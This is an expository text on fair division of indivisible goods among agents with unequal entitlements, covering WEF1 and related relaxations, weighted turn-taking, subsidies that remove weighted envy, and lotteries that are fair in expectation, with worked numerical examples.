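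*On best of both worlds allocations with subadditive valuations* (2026) explains a difficulty with unequal entitlements. When entitlements are equal, one agent can leave with a single valuable good without lowering the others' maximin shares. When they are unequal, the others' AnyPrice shares can fall to zero if the agent who leaves has a small entitlement. Suppose four agents with entitlements of 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent share three identical goods. Each of the two agents with 40 per cent can afford one good at any prices. If an agent with 10 per cent leaves with a good, those two are each entitled to 44 per cent of the remaining two goods, and at equal prices neither can afford one.

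The AnyPrice share also applies when a bundle's value is not the sum of its goods' values. *On the Fair Allocation to Asymmetric Agents with Binary XOS Valuations* (2026) studies a model where each agent has several wish lists and values a bundle by the largest number of its goods that appear on any one list. It proves that everyone in this model can get half of their AnyPrice share.

Agents may still disagree about which share to use, since each will prefer the one that gives her the most. A share is feasible if, whenever all agents are judged by it, some allocation gives each of them at least her share. Babaioff and Feige proved that, with additive values, some allocation gives every agent at least half of whichever feasible share she chooses. For example, an agent with 35 per cent of the total claim can choose the value she could secure by dividing the goods into two bundles and taking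 the worse one. This share is feasible because at most two agents can have claims of 35 per cent or more. No fraction above one half can be guaranteed in general.

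## What can be guaranteed when no allocation passes the test?

Measuring each agent against a share is one fallback when no allocation is weighted envy-free. Another is to keep comparing the agents with each other and tolerate a little envy. With equal claims, the usual limit is envy-freeness up to one good. Chakraborty and colleagues extend this to unequal weights. They call an allocation weighted envy-free up to one good, or WEF1, if for every pair of agents i and j, where j holds something, some good g in j's bundle satisfies

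v_i(A_i)/w_i ≥ (v_i(A_j) − v_i(g))/w_j.

The condition removes a good only hypothetically, and it limits agent i's weighted envy towards j to v_i(g)/w_j, where g is the good in j's bundle that i values most.

The facility's eleven equal slots have no weighted envy-free division, but two kinds of division are WEF1. In the first, Alice gets seven slots and Bob and Charlie get two each. They envy Alice because she has 7/3 slots per unit of weight and they have 2, but removing one of her slots brings her down to 2 as well. Giving Alice six slots, Bob three and Charlie two also passes, because removing one of Bob's slots leaves everyone with 2 per unit of weight. Giving them eight, two and one fails, because Alice would still have 7/3 per unit of weight after losing a slot, while Charlie has only 1.

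### Taking turns according to weight

A WEF1 allocation exists for any positive weights and any additive valuations, and weighted turn-taking finds one. Agents pick their favourite remaining goods one at a time, and each pick goes to the agent who has made the fewest picks per unit of weight.

Suppose that Ann has weight 1, Ben has weight 2, and they value six goods as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
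|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 13 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 28 |
| Ben | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 24 |

No allocation is weighted envy-free. Ann needs a third of her total, so at least 10 points, and Ben can spare goods worth at most 8 to him, which rules out giving her good A. Any other bundle worth at least 10 to her and at most 8 to him would have to include B and D, the only remaining goods that she values more than he does, and leave out C and E. That leaves at most B, D and F, which together are worth only 9 to her.

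If ties go to Ann, the picks run like this:

| Turn | Ann's picks per unit of weight | Ben's picks per unit of weight | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ann takes A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Ben takes C |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Ben takes B |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Ann takes D |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Ben takes E |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | Ben takes F |

Ann ends up with 16 points and values Ben's bundle at 12, or 6 per unit of weight, so she has no weighted envy. Ben has 13 points, or 6.5 per unit of weight, and values Ann's bundle at 11. His weighted envy is 4.5, but without good A her bundle is worth 2 to him, so the allocation is WEF1. If ties went to Ben, he would take A first and Ann would have weighted envy instead.

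### Why this always works

Chakraborty and colleagues explain their proof with buckets of water. Suppose Alice and Bob are any two agents, and Alice is judging Bob's bundle. Each time Alice picks, she receives a bucket holding one litre of water. For each pick after his first, Bob receives an empty bucket with a capacity of w_A/w_B litres, where w_A and w_B are Alice's and Bob's weights. Alice may pour water from each of her buckets into any of Bob's buckets that arrive after it.

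1. Suppose Bob is about to pick again after k picks, and Alice has made t picks. The rule chose Bob, so k/w_B is at most t/w_A, which means that t is at least k · w_A/w_B.
2. Alice has therefore received at least as much water as Bob's buckets can hold, including the new one. This is true at each of his picks, so she can fill all his buckets as they arrive.
3. Each drop of water passes from a good that Alice picked to one that Bob picked later. Bob's good was still available when Alice chose hers, so she values hers at least as much.
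4. Adding up all the water, Alice values her own bundle at no less than w_A/w_B times Bob's bundle without his first good. Dividing by w_A gives the WEF1 condition.

In the example, Ben has twice Ann's weight, so it takes two of his picks to offset her second pick, and he has already picked twice by then.

Manurangsi and colleagues shortened the algebra behind this picture in 2025 using Abel's summation formula, which rewrites a sum of products in terms of the steps between successive values. Alice's advantage over Bob becomes a sum in which each drop in value from one of her picks to the next is multiplied by a quantity at least as large as the water she has left over. Neither factor is negative, so the sum can't be either. With many goods, Alice usually values her own picks well above Bob's later ones, so the method often leaves no weighted envy.

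When all the goods are identical, the method becomes Adams' method for apportioning parliamentary seats, in which every state gets one seat before any state gets a second. For the facility, it gives 7, 2 and 2 slots if ties go to Alice, and 6, 3 and 2 if they go to Bob. In 2026, Teh proved that a WEF1 allocation also always exists for a mix of goods and unwelcome tasks, if the envious agent may remove a task from her own bundle instead of a good from the other's.

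### Swapping bundles fails

Taking turns adapts well to weights, but other methods designed for equal claims do not. Lipton and colleagues' method, for example, gives out goods one at a time, always to someone nobody envies. If everyone is envied, agents who envy each other in a circle swap bundles, but with unequal weights the swap can leave one of them worse off.

Chakraborty and colleagues give an example of how badly this can turn out, with two agents of weights 1 and 2 and twelve goods. The agent with weight 1 values the first good at 1, the next ten at 0.21 each and the last at 0.1. The agent with weight 2 values the first at 1.1, the next ten at 0.2 each and the last at 0.1.

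1. The light agent receives the first good. The heavy agent now has weighted envy, so he receives the next ten.
2. These are worth 2 to him, or 1 per unit of weight, so he still envies the light agent's good, which he values at 1.1.
3. The light agent values his ten goods at 2.1, or 1.05 per unit of weight, and her own good at 1. Each now envies the other, so they swap.
4. The heavy agent is left with a single good worth 1.1 to him, or 0.55 per unit of weight. The light agent's ten goods are worth 2 to him, and 1.8 after he removes one. Even if he also gets the last good, he has only 0.6 per unit of weight.

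The swap causes the failure. If the two agents had kept their bundles, either could have taken the last good and the allocation would have been WEF1. Splitting each of the ten goods into many smaller ones increases the number of removals needed, so no fixed number is always enough with this method. The method does work when all agents have the same valuation. A cycle of envy is then impossible, because each agent in it would need to have less value per unit of weight than the next, all the way around.

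### Fairness without waste

A WEF1 allocation can be wasteful. Suppose that two agents with equal weights share two goods, which the first agent values at 0.5 each and the second at 0.8 and 0.2. If the first agent picks first and takes the good that the second values at 0.8, swapping the goods would help the second agent without hurting the first. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

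Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, with equal weights, an allocation that maximises the Nash welfare, the product of all agents' values for their own bundles, is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good. The natural weighted version raises each agent's value to the power of her weight before multiplying. If there are W identical goods, maximising this product gives every agent exactly as many goods as her weight.

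For some numbers of goods, choosing the allocation with the largest weighted product can favour the heavy agent too much. Suppose agents with weights 1 and 4 share seven identical goods. Giving the light agent one good and the heavy agent six yields a weighted product of 1 × 6⁴ = 1,296, while giving them two and five yields 2 × 5⁴ = 1,250. The rule therefore gives the light agent one good. But even after losing one good, the heavy agent has 5/4 goods per unit of weight, compared with 1 for the light agent, so this allocation is not WEF1, although the split into two and five is. Chakraborty and colleagues extend this example to show that no fixed number of removals is always enough to eliminate envy under this rule.

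Other methods combine WEF1 with Pareto optimality. The one for two agents adapts the adjusted winner procedure, a well-known method for dividing divisible goods. It ranks the goods by the ratio of Ann's value to Ben's and gives Ann goods from the top of the list until removing one good from Ben's bundle is enough to end any weighted envy she has. For the six goods above, the list starts with D and A. With D alone, she has 3 points, while Ben's bundle without A is worth 6 to her per unit of weight. With both, she has 16 and the procedure stops. The result is the same division as before, so taking turns happened to give a Pareto optimal division in this case.

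For more agents, the algorithm uses an imaginary market. Every good has a price, and agents may hold only goods that give them the most value per unit of money. They therefore cannot get more value from the same budget, which makes the allocation Pareto optimal. It is also WEF1 if each agent's spending per unit of weight, after one good is removed from their bundle, is no more than any other agent's. The algorithm moves goods from large spenders to small ones, and when no more goods can be moved, it raises the prices of the small spenders' goods. Its running time grows with the values and weights, so it is slow when these numbers are large.

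### One good per rival can add up to many goods

With equal weights and a complete allocation, an agent who is envy-free up to one good towards everybody is at most one good short of her proportional share. With unequal weights, she can be several goods short. Adding up her WEF1 conditions towards the other n − 1 agents, as in the proof that weighted envy-freeness implies weighted proportionality, gives

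v_i(A_i) ≥ (w_i/W) · (v_i(M) − v_i(S)),

where S contains one good from each of the other bundles. She may therefore fall short by w_i/W times the value of up to n − 1 goods. That is at most one good's worth if her share of the total weight is no more than 1/(n − 1), which always holds with two agents or equal weights. With three agents, it can fail for anyone who holds more than half of the weight.

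Suppose that agents with weights 8, 1 and 1 share three identical goods. If one agent got nothing, another would have at least two goods, and removing one of them would not end the first agent's envy. A WEF1 allocation must therefore give each agent exactly one good. The heavy agent's proportional share is 2.4 goods, but even with an extra good she would have only 2, so here no WEF1 allocation is weighted proportional up to one good (WPROP1). Chakraborty and colleagues proved that with n > 2 agents, the shortfall can be as large as n − 1 goods.

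WEF1 also does not guarantee any fixed fraction of the weighted maximin share. Suppose two agents with weights 100 and 1 both value one good at 10,000 and a hundred others at 1 each. If they take turns picking in proportion to their weights, the light agent gets a single good worth 1, although her weighted maximin share is 100. But Teh notes that if every value is 0 or 1, every WEF1 allocation gives all agents their weighted maximin share.

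### Is WEF1 too strict towards heavy agents?

Removing a good from a heavy agent's bundle has little effect on the bundle's value per unit of weight. If the weights are 1 and 100 and every good is worth 1, removing one good from the heavy agent's bundle lowers this value by only 0.01, while removing one from the light agent's bundle lowers it by 1. WEF1 therefore gives the light agent almost exact fairness but allows an error against the heavy agent of up to a whole good per unit of weight. With 103 identical goods, the light agent's exact share is about 1.02, but WEF1 requires her to get two, because if she had one, the heavy agent would still have 1.01 per unit of weight after losing a good.

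Chakraborty and colleagues raised this objection themselves and proposed a weaker standard called WWEF1. An allocation passes if the envy disappears after either removing a good from the envied bundle or adding a copy of that good to the envious agent's bundle. With additive values, this caps the weighted envy at v_i(g) divided by the smaller of the two weights. In the example, WWEF1 allows the light agent to have a single good, because adding a copy of another would bring her to 2, above the heavy agent's 1.02. It would still allow her only one good if the heavy agent had 200, although her exact share would then be 1.99.

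Allocations that maximise the weighted Nash welfare always satisfy WWEF1. If one agent's envy exceeded this limit, moving a suitable good to her from the envied bundle would increase the weighted product, which is impossible at the maximum. This makes WWEF1 attractive, but it uses whichever correction permits more envy, so it can round either agent's share down by almost a whole good.

### Choosing whom to favour

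In their 2021 paper on weighted fairness notions, Chakraborty and colleagues combined the two corrections in fixed proportions. An allocation satisfies WEF(x, y) if for every pair of agents i and j, where j holds something, some good g in j's bundle satisfies

(v_i(A_i) + y · v_i(g))/w_i ≥ (v_i(A_j) − x · v_i(g))/w_j.

WEF(x, y) relaxes weighted envy-freeness by subtracting a fraction x of the value of one good in the envied bundle from that bundle's value and adding a fraction y of it to the value of the envious agent's own bundle. WEF(0, 0) is weighted envy-freeness, and WEF(1, 0) is WEF1. Only the sum x + y matters when weights are equal, but when they differ, a high x protects agents with smaller weights and a high y protects those with larger weights.

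If x + y is less than 1, some problems have no suitable allocation, as two equal agents and a single good show. If x + y = 1, a suitable allocation always exists, and we can find it by taking turns in a slightly different order. The next pick goes to the agent with the lowest value of

(t_i + 1 − x)/w_i,

where t_i is the number of picks she has made. For x = 1, this is the order from before. For x = 1/2, it matches Webster's method of apportionment, which is the only unbiased method under several definitions of bias. That makes 1/2 a natural default for anyone with no reason to favour either side.

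The choice of x can change the result completely. In the earlier example of three identical goods and weights of 4, 1 and 1, these divisions pass:

| Value of x (with y = 1 − x) | Divisions that pass (heaviest agent first) |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 2, 1, 0 or 2, 0, 1 |
| Above 2/3 | 1, 1, 1 |

For any two different values of x, some problem has no allocation that satisfies both conditions. Suppose two agents have weights 101 and 1, and the goods are identical. The light agent gets her first good only once the heavy agent has about 100 · (1 − x) goods, which is 50 if x = 0.5 and 60 if x = 0.4. With 56 goods, x = 0.5 therefore requires the light agent to have one, while x = 0.4 requires her to have none. The same conflict occurs for any two values of x, however close, if the weight ratio is large enough. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that it occurs even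 if every agent compares her bundle only with a share of the whole.

WEF1 does not imply WPROP1 because WEF1 removes a good from the envied bundle, which favors agents with small weights, while WPROP1 adds a good to the agent's own bundle, which favors those with large weights. WEF(0, 1), from the same family as WEF1, does imply WPROP1.

Every allocation that satisfies WEF(x, 1 − x) for some x also satisfies WWEF1. For every x, there are problems in which every allocation that maximises weighted Nash welfare violates WEF(x, 1 − x).

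No value of x guarantees that everybody gets within one good of their exact share when the goods are identical. WEF(0, 1) never gives an agent less than her exact share rounded down, and WEF(1, 0) never gives her more than her exact share rounded up. For values in between, neither limit is guaranteed. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a separate rule that respects both limits. For each agent, it takes the fraction of her total value that she receives and subtracts her fraction of the total weight. It then makes the smallest of these differences as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. With weights of 4, 1 and 1, it gives the heavy agent two of the three goods. Its results are easy to explain, because no other division has a smaller worst shortfall.

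The 2021 paper left open whether WEF(x, 1 − x) is compatible with Pareto optimality when x is below 1. Barman and Verma (2026), in *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, come close to an answer for x = 0. They state that for any weights, there is an allocation in which every agent could end all her weighted envy by adding one good to her own bundle, and that no other allocation, even one that divides goods, would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The envy guarantee is slightly weaker than WEF(0, 1) because the added good need not come from the envied bundle. They omit the proof for unequal weights, which they say closely follows the one for equal weights.

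### When removing any good must be enough

WEF1 lets the envious agent remove the good she likes best, which may be the most valuable item in the whole collection. A stricter standard, WEFX, requires the envy to disappear whichever good we remove from the envied bundle. With equal weights, such allocations always exist for two or three agents. Hajiaghayi, Springer and Yami (2023), in *Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods or Chores with Entitlements*, proved that with unequal weights they can fail to exist even for two. The values in their example, as printed in the published version by Springer and colleagues, are:

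| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (weight 0.44) | 0 | 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Agent 2 (weight 0.56) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The number 1.62 is the golden ratio, rounded. Every allocation falls into one of four cases, depending on what agent 1 receives.

- She gets neither good 3 nor good 4. Her bundle is worth at most 1, or 2.27 per unit of weight. Agent 2's bundle is worth at least 2.89 per unit of weight to her after losing any one good.
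- She gets both. Agent 2 has nothing that he values, and at least one of the two goods remains in her bundle whichever good he removes.
- She gets one of them and at least one other good. Agent 2 has 1.79 per unit of weight. Removing good 1 or good 2 from her bundle changes nothing for him, so he still values it at 2.27 per unit of weight.
- She gets one of them and nothing else. She has 3.68 per unit of weight, and agent 2's bundle without good 1 is worth 4.68 to her.

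In the best of these allocations, the envious agent has about 78.6 per cent of what she would need. The third and fourth cases rely on removing goods that are worthless to the envious agent, which some definitions of the standard do not allow. But the example does not depend on this, because all four cases still fail if agent 1 values good 1 at 0.01 and agent 2 values goods 1 and 2 at 0.01 and 0.02.

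Hajiaghayi and colleagues give a similar example for three agents, with weights of 3/19, 7/19 and 9/19. They also describe cases in which WEFX allocations exist, such as when all agents have the same valuation. We can then hand out the goods from most to least valuable, each time to the agent with the least value per unit of weight. Nobody envies an agent just before she receives her last good, and that good is the least valuable in her bundle, so removing any good from her bundle eliminates the envy. The paper extends this claim to agents who only rank the goods in the same order, but that cannot be right, because both agents in the example above can rank goods 3 and 4 first, then good 2, then good 1.

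Another favourable case is when one agent's weight is a whole-number multiple W of the other's. The heavy agent sorts the goods into W + 1 bundles, always adding her favourite remaining good to the bundle she currently values least. The light agent picks one bundle and the heavy agent keeps the rest. The light agent picks her favourite, which is worth at least as much to her as the average of the other bundles, so she has no weighted envy. The heavy agent values each of her W bundles at least as much as the light agent's bundle with any one good removed, so removing any one good from that bundle eliminates any weighted envy she has.

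Ben would sort his and Ann's six goods into three bundles, with A alone, C with D, and B with E and F. Ann would take A, and Ben would keep the other five goods, which are worth 15 to him, or 7.5 per unit of weight. His weighted envy would be 1.5, compared with 4.5 after taking turns. The exception is useful because heirs' entitlements are commonly in small whole-number ratios.

For two agents with arbitrary weights, Hajiaghayi and colleagues can guarantee only the fraction w/(2∛m) of what WEFX requires, where w is the larger agent's share of the total weight and m is the number of goods. With 1,000 goods, that is at most 5 per cent, far below the 78.6 per cent that their example allows. *Understanding EFX Allocations* (2025) proves that if every agent values each good at 0 or 1, an allocation that is both WEFX and Pareto optimal exists for any number of agents, and gives a polynomial-time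 method to find it. It also shows that even a weakened form of WEFX can fail in very restricted settings.

### When extra goods are worth less and less

All these guarantees assume additive values. A valuation is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if a good adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. With equal weights, an allocation that is envy-free up to one good exists for such valuations, and for any others in which extra goods never reduce a bundle's value. With unequal weights, even WWEF1 can be impossible for two agents with submodular valuations.

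In the example by Chakraborty and colleagues, the light agent has weight 1 and values a bundle at the number of goods in it. The heavy agent has weight 2 and wants only one good, no matter which, so he values any nonempty bundle at 1. Suppose there are six goods.

1. If the light agent gets two or more, the heavy agent has at most 1/2 per unit of weight and values her bundle at 1. Removing a good from her bundle still leaves one, and adding a good to his own gains him nothing, so his envy remains.
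2. If the light agent gets at most one good, the heavy agent has at least five, which she values at 2.5 per unit of weight. Adding a good to her bundle brings her to 2 at most, and removing one from his leaves 2 per unit of weight against her 1.

The heavy agent is entitled to twice as much value as the light agent, but no bundle is worth more than 1 to him. It would be sensible to give him one good and the light agent the other five, but no version of the test so far accepts that allocation. *Weighted Envy-Freeness for Submodular Valuations* (2022) points out that both agents have about the simplest submodular valuations there are, since each extra good adds either 0 or 1, and argues that such valuations need their own weighted standards.

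## Can money or a lottery remove the weighted envy?

WEF1 tolerates weighted envy worth up to one good. Heirs and business partners often settle such differences with money, which they can split into any amounts. Suppose each agent i also receives a payment p_i of zero or more. The outcome is weighted envy-free if, for all agents i and j,

(v_i(A_i) + p_i)/w_i ≥ (v_i(A_j) + p_j)/w_j.

Payments count in the comparison just as goods do, so paying one agent can make another envious. Researchers usually assume that a unit of money is worth one unit of value to every agent. Agents must therefore state their values in money, and the scale of each agent's values now matters.

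Money can remove the envy between Ann, who has weight 1, and Ben, who has weight 2. Ann values goods A, B and C at 6, 3 and 1, and Ben values them at 4, 4 and 2. If Ann takes A and Ben takes B and C, Ben gets 3 per unit of weight and envies Ann, whose bundle he values at 4. Paying him 2 raises his value per unit of weight to 4, which ends his envy. Ann doesn't envy him either, because she has 6 and values his goods and money together at (4 + 2)/2 = 3 per unit of weight.

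Money cannot remove the weighted envy from every allocation. If Ann takes B and Ben takes A and C, Ann has weighted envy of 0.5 and Ben has 1. Any payment to one of them lowers that person's envy and raises the other's by the same amount, so no payment can bring both to zero.

### When payments can work

For any two agents i and j, let

e_ij = v_i(A_j)/w_j − v_i(A_i)/w_i.

This is agent i's weighted envy towards j, except that it is negative when she values her own bundle more than j's, relative to their entitlements. The weighted envy graph has an arrow from every agent to every other, labelled with this number. Klein Elmalem, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Said Money Won't Solve All Your Problems?*, proved that payments can make an allocation weighted envy-free exactly when no cycle of arrows has a positive total. We call such an allocation repairable.

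1. If payments remove all weighted envy, then e_ij ≤ p_i/w_i − p_j/w_j for every pair. Adding these inequalities around a cycle cancels all the payments, so the total of the cycle is at most zero.
2. If no cycle has a positive total, pay each agent i her weight times the largest total on any path of arrows that starts at i, counting an empty path as zero. A path from j becomes a path from i if we put the arrow from i to j in front of it. So p_i/w_i is at least e_ij + p_j/w_j, which is the condition for weighted envy-freeness.

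These payments are the smallest possible for that allocation, and at least one agent receives no payment. Checking an allocation and computing its payments takes O(mn + n³) time. Finding the allocation that needs the least money is NP-hard, because it would also determine whether a weighted envy-free allocation exists without money.

The subsidy needed can depend heavily on the allocation. *Weighted Envy-free Allocation with Subsidy* (Aziz, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a spouse entitled to half of an estate and two children entitled to a quarter each. The spouse values the house at 100 and the car at 40, the older child values them at 70 and 60, and the younger child wants neither. If the spouse takes both, each child needs a payment of 65, the younger only because she would otherwise envy her sibling's money. If the spouse takes the house and the older child takes the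 car, nobody needs a payment.

The people sharing the goods can fund the payments themselves. Lowering every payment by the same amount per unit of weight does not change any comparison, so the payments can always be made to add up to zero. In Ann and Ben's case, Ann can pay Ben 2/3 instead of an outsider paying him 2.

### Why swapping bundles no longer helps

With equal weights, any n bundles have a repairable assignment to the agents. Halpern and Shah proved in 2019 that it is enough to hand out the bundles so that the total value is as large as possible. This fails with unequal weights, because swapping two bundles also changes the weights that divide them. For two agents, the cycle condition becomes

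(v_2(A_1) − v_1(A_1))/w_1 ≤ (v_2(A_2) − v_1(A_2))/w_2.

In an example from Klein Elmalem and colleagues, agents with weights 1 and 10 share two goods. We can think of them as a single person and a household of ten, with two houses. The single person values the houses at 5 and 7, and the household values them at 10 and 8. The household therefore values the first house at 5 more than the single person does and the second at 1 more. If each gets one house, neither assignment is repairable:

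- If the single person takes the first house, the household needs a payment of at least 92, but the single person will accept a payment to them of at most 43.
- If the single person takes the second house, the household needs at least 70 and the single person will accept at most 65.

Paying the single person as well does not help, because it raises both limits by ten times that payment. With equal weights, giving the second house to the single person would be envy-free without any money.

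In house allocation with equal weights, there is always an assignment whose envy payments can remove. Dai and colleagues found that with unequal weights, some problems have no such assignment. The unequal weights and the one-house rule cause this together. If the household could take both houses, the single person would need a payment of only 1.2, because the single person values the two houses at 12 in total, or 1.2 per member of the household.

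If agents can receive any number of goods, a repairable allocation always exists. When valuations are additive, giving each good to an agent who values it most produces one, because no one then values a bundle more than its owner does. When all agents have the same valuation, every allocation is repairable, because the values cancel around each cycle.

An allocation that payments can make weighted envy-free need not have the largest total value, even among rearrangements of the same bundles. *Weighted Envy Freeness With Bounded Subsidies* (Klein Elmalem, Gonen and Segal-Halevi, 2025) gives an example with two agents of weights 2 and 3. The light agent values two goods at 8 and 10, and the heavy agent values them at 6 and 7. If the light agent gets the first good and the heavy agent gets the second plus a payment of 2, the result is weighted envy-free, although swapping the goods would raise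 their total value from 15 to 16.

### How much money is needed

Suppose the investors in the shared facility, with weights 3, 1 and 1, must also allocate a single machine. Bob values it at 100, and Alice and Charlie value it at 99. If Alice took it, Bob would need a payment of 100/3 to stop envying her, but Alice would have only 99/3 per unit of weight and would envy his payment. Payments can remove the envy only if Bob gets the machine. Alice then needs 3 × 99 = 297 and Charlie needs 99, for a total of 396. If everybody valued the machine at 100, Alice could take it and the other two would need about 67 in total, roughly a sixth as much.

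Klein Elmalem and colleagues proved limits on the total payment for additive valuations. In the table, V is the highest value that any agent puts on a good, w_min is the smallest weight and w_2 is the second smallest.

| Agents' values | Total that some problems need | Total that is always enough | Weights 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | (W/w_min − 1) · V | (W − w_min) · V, for whole-number weights without a common factor | 5V |
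| The same for all agents | (n − 1) · V | (n − 1) · V | 2V |
| 0 or 1 | W/w_2 − 1 | W/w_min − 1 | between 2 and 5 |

For equal weights, the first row gives (n − 1) · V on both sides, which Brustle and colleagues proved in 2020. With unequal weights, the money needed depends on how small the lightest agent's share is, because she may value a good most, and everyone else then needs money in proportion to their own weights.

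The method behind the upper limit in the first row allocates goods in rounds. In each round, agent i receives w_i goods, and the goods are allocated to maximize total value, with worthless dummy goods filling any gaps. The value of a round's bundle per unit of weight is then the average value of its goods. No cycle can have a positive total, because the agents in it could then raise the total value on average by each passing one randomly chosen good around the cycle, and the total value is already as large as possible.

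The two limits in the first row agree when every weight is a multiple of the smallest, but otherwise they can be far apart. For districts with weights 3,001 and 1,000, some problems need 3.001V, while the rounds guarantee only that 3,001V is enough. For two agents, the paper's variant of the adjusted winner procedure gives a much better limit. It gives the contested good, the one at which the ranked list splits, to whoever values it more. Moving one good from the envied bundle to the envious agent's would then remove any weighted envy, so a payment of V · (1 + w_i/w_j) to the envious agent i is enough. This is at most 4.001V for the two districts. The paper first scales both agents' totals to 1, but using the scaled values to decide who gets the contested good would be a mistake. If a single good were worth 1 to Ann and 100 to Ben, they would appear to value it equally, but payments could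 remove the weighted envy only if Ben got it.

Even tiny differences in weight can make envy expensive to remove. Suppose three investors with weights 1, 0.99 and 0.98 share nine identical goods, which the first values very slightly more than the second, and the second very slightly more than the third. With equal weights, they could take three each and would need no payments. With these weights, payments can't remove all the envy from that division, because Klein Elmalem and colleagues proved that an agent who values identical goods more must hold at least as many per unit of weight. The cheapest division that payments can make envy-free is four, three and two, and the payments add up to the value of about 2.9 goods. Three goods each and payments worth less than a tenth of a good would leave almost no envy.

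These are worst cases. *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation* (Wu, 2026) calculates how much money a large group with equal weights typically needs when the values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If n agents share at least n goods and r goods are left over after an even split, the total is about n − r, because the agents who are one good short each need about the value of one good. For 1,000 agents and 1,500 goods, that is about 500, compared with a worst case of 999. If the goods divide evenly, the total is probably zero with at least two goods each, and of order log n with one.

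### Money and WEF1 can conflict

With equal weights, Brustle and colleagues' method finds an allocation that is repairable and, even before any payments, envy-free up to one good. Klein Elmalem and colleagues proved that unequal weights can make this impossible. Suppose Ann has weight 1 and values each of two identical goods at 1, while Ben has weight 1.1 and values each at 2. Giving them one good each is WEF1 but not repairable. Ben values each good at 1 more than Ann does, and dividing that difference by the owner's weight gives 1/1 for Ann's good, which is greater than the 1/1.1 for Ben's.

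Money can remove the weighted envy only if Ben gets both goods and Ann gets a payment of about 1.82. Without the payment, Ann has nothing, and she would still envy Ben if he lost one good. So Ann and Ben must choose between a division that is nearly fair without money and one that is exactly fair with it.

### A lottery that is fair before the draw

A lottery needs no money and no common scale for values. Suppose each good goes to agent i with probability w_i/W. Then for every pair of agents i and j,

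(expected value to i of j's bundle)/w_j = (w_j/W) · v_i(M)/w_j = v_i(M)/W.

This is the same for every j, so nobody has weighted envy in expectation. Giving all the goods to one agent, drawn with the same probabilities, also removes weighted envy in expectation, even if valuations are not additive. Under that lottery, Alice would win the whole facility with probability 3/5, and two of the three investors would always get nothing.

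Drawing each good separately is less extreme but still unreliable. If the facility has ten equally useful slots, there is only about a 9 per cent chance that Alice gets six and the others two each, and about an 11 per cent chance that Bob gets none. The lottery should therefore also limit how unfair each possible outcome can be.

Hoefer, Schmalhofer and Varricchio (2023), in *Best of Both Worlds*, and Aziz, Ganguly and Micha (2023) found lotteries that do this for additive valuations. Hoefer and colleagues treat each good as food. Every agent eats her favourite remaining good at a speed equal to her weight, and the fraction of each good she eats becomes her probability of winning it. At every moment, she is eating something she likes at least as much as what anyone else is eating, so by her own valuation, her expected share per unit of weight is worth at least as much as anyone else's. The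 method needs only each agent's ranking of the goods.

In their example, three agents with weights 3, 2 and 1 value four goods as follows.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (weight 3) | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Agent 2 (weight 2) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent 3 (weight 1) | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Agent 1 eats good 1 while the other two eat good 2, so agent 2 gets two thirds of good 2 and agent 3 gets one third. Both goods run out at the same time. All three then eat good 3, then good 4, and get 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of each.

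The draws for different goods must be linked. Hoefer and colleagues use a theorem by Budish and colleagues to ensure that, for every k, the number of goods an agent wins from her k favourites equals its expected value rounded up or down. In the example, this leaves four possible outcomes.

| Probability | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | goods 1 and 3 | goods 2 and 4 | nothing |
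| 1/6 | goods 1 and 3 | good 2 | good 4 |
| 1/6 | goods 1 and 4 | good 2 | good 3 |
| 1/3 | goods 1 and 4 | good 3 | good 2 |

Every outcome is weighted proportional up to one good, and any weighted envy would disappear if one good moved from the envied bundle to the envious agent's. The second property is called WEF1T (T for transfer), or WEF(1, 1) in the notation of Chakraborty and colleagues. It is weaker than WEF1. The outcome in the first row is not WEF1, because agent 3 has nothing and agent 2 would still have something after losing a good.

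### Why every draw cannot be WEF1

With equal weights, a lottery can be envy-free in expectation and envy-free up to one good in every outcome. With unequal weights, this can be impossible even for two agents and two identical goods. If one agent got both goods, the other would have nothing and would still envy her after she lost one. Every WEF1 outcome must therefore give each agent one good. But if the weights are 1 and 4, weighted envy-freeness in expectation requires the agent with weight 1 to receive 0.4 goods on average.

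The weaker standard allows a lottery that gives the heavy agent both goods with probability 0.6 and each agent one good with probability 0.4. Hoefer and colleagues proved that one transfer is the best possible guarantee in the WEF(x, y) family. If the weights are almost equal, giving both goods to the heavier agent fails WEF(x, y) whenever x + y is below 2.

The conflict between money and WEF1 arose with the same two goods, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via Subsidies* (Panchapakesan and Vaish, 2026) explains the connection. If every rescaling of the agents' values leaves some WEF1 allocation repairable, then there is a lottery that is weighted envy-free in expectation and WEF1 in every outcome. No such lottery exists for two identical goods and unequal weights, so some rescaling must leave no repairable WEF1 allocation. Doubling the heavier agent's values has this effect, as in Ann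 and Ben's case.

Their theorem, published in October 2026, applies to any standard that does not depend on the scale of the agents' values. The proof starts by assuming that no suitable lottery exists. Duality, a standard tool for linear inequalities, then gives a weighted combination of the comparisons between agents that is negative for every allocation meeting the standard. After a suitable rescaling, the combination splits into cycles, and payments cancel around each cycle, so none of these allocations is repairable. The proof does not show how to find the lottery.

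For two agents, the converse also holds. A lottery with WEF1T outcomes always exists, so two agents always have an allocation that is both WEF1T and repairable. Klein Elmalem and colleagues left open whether the same is true for three or more agents.

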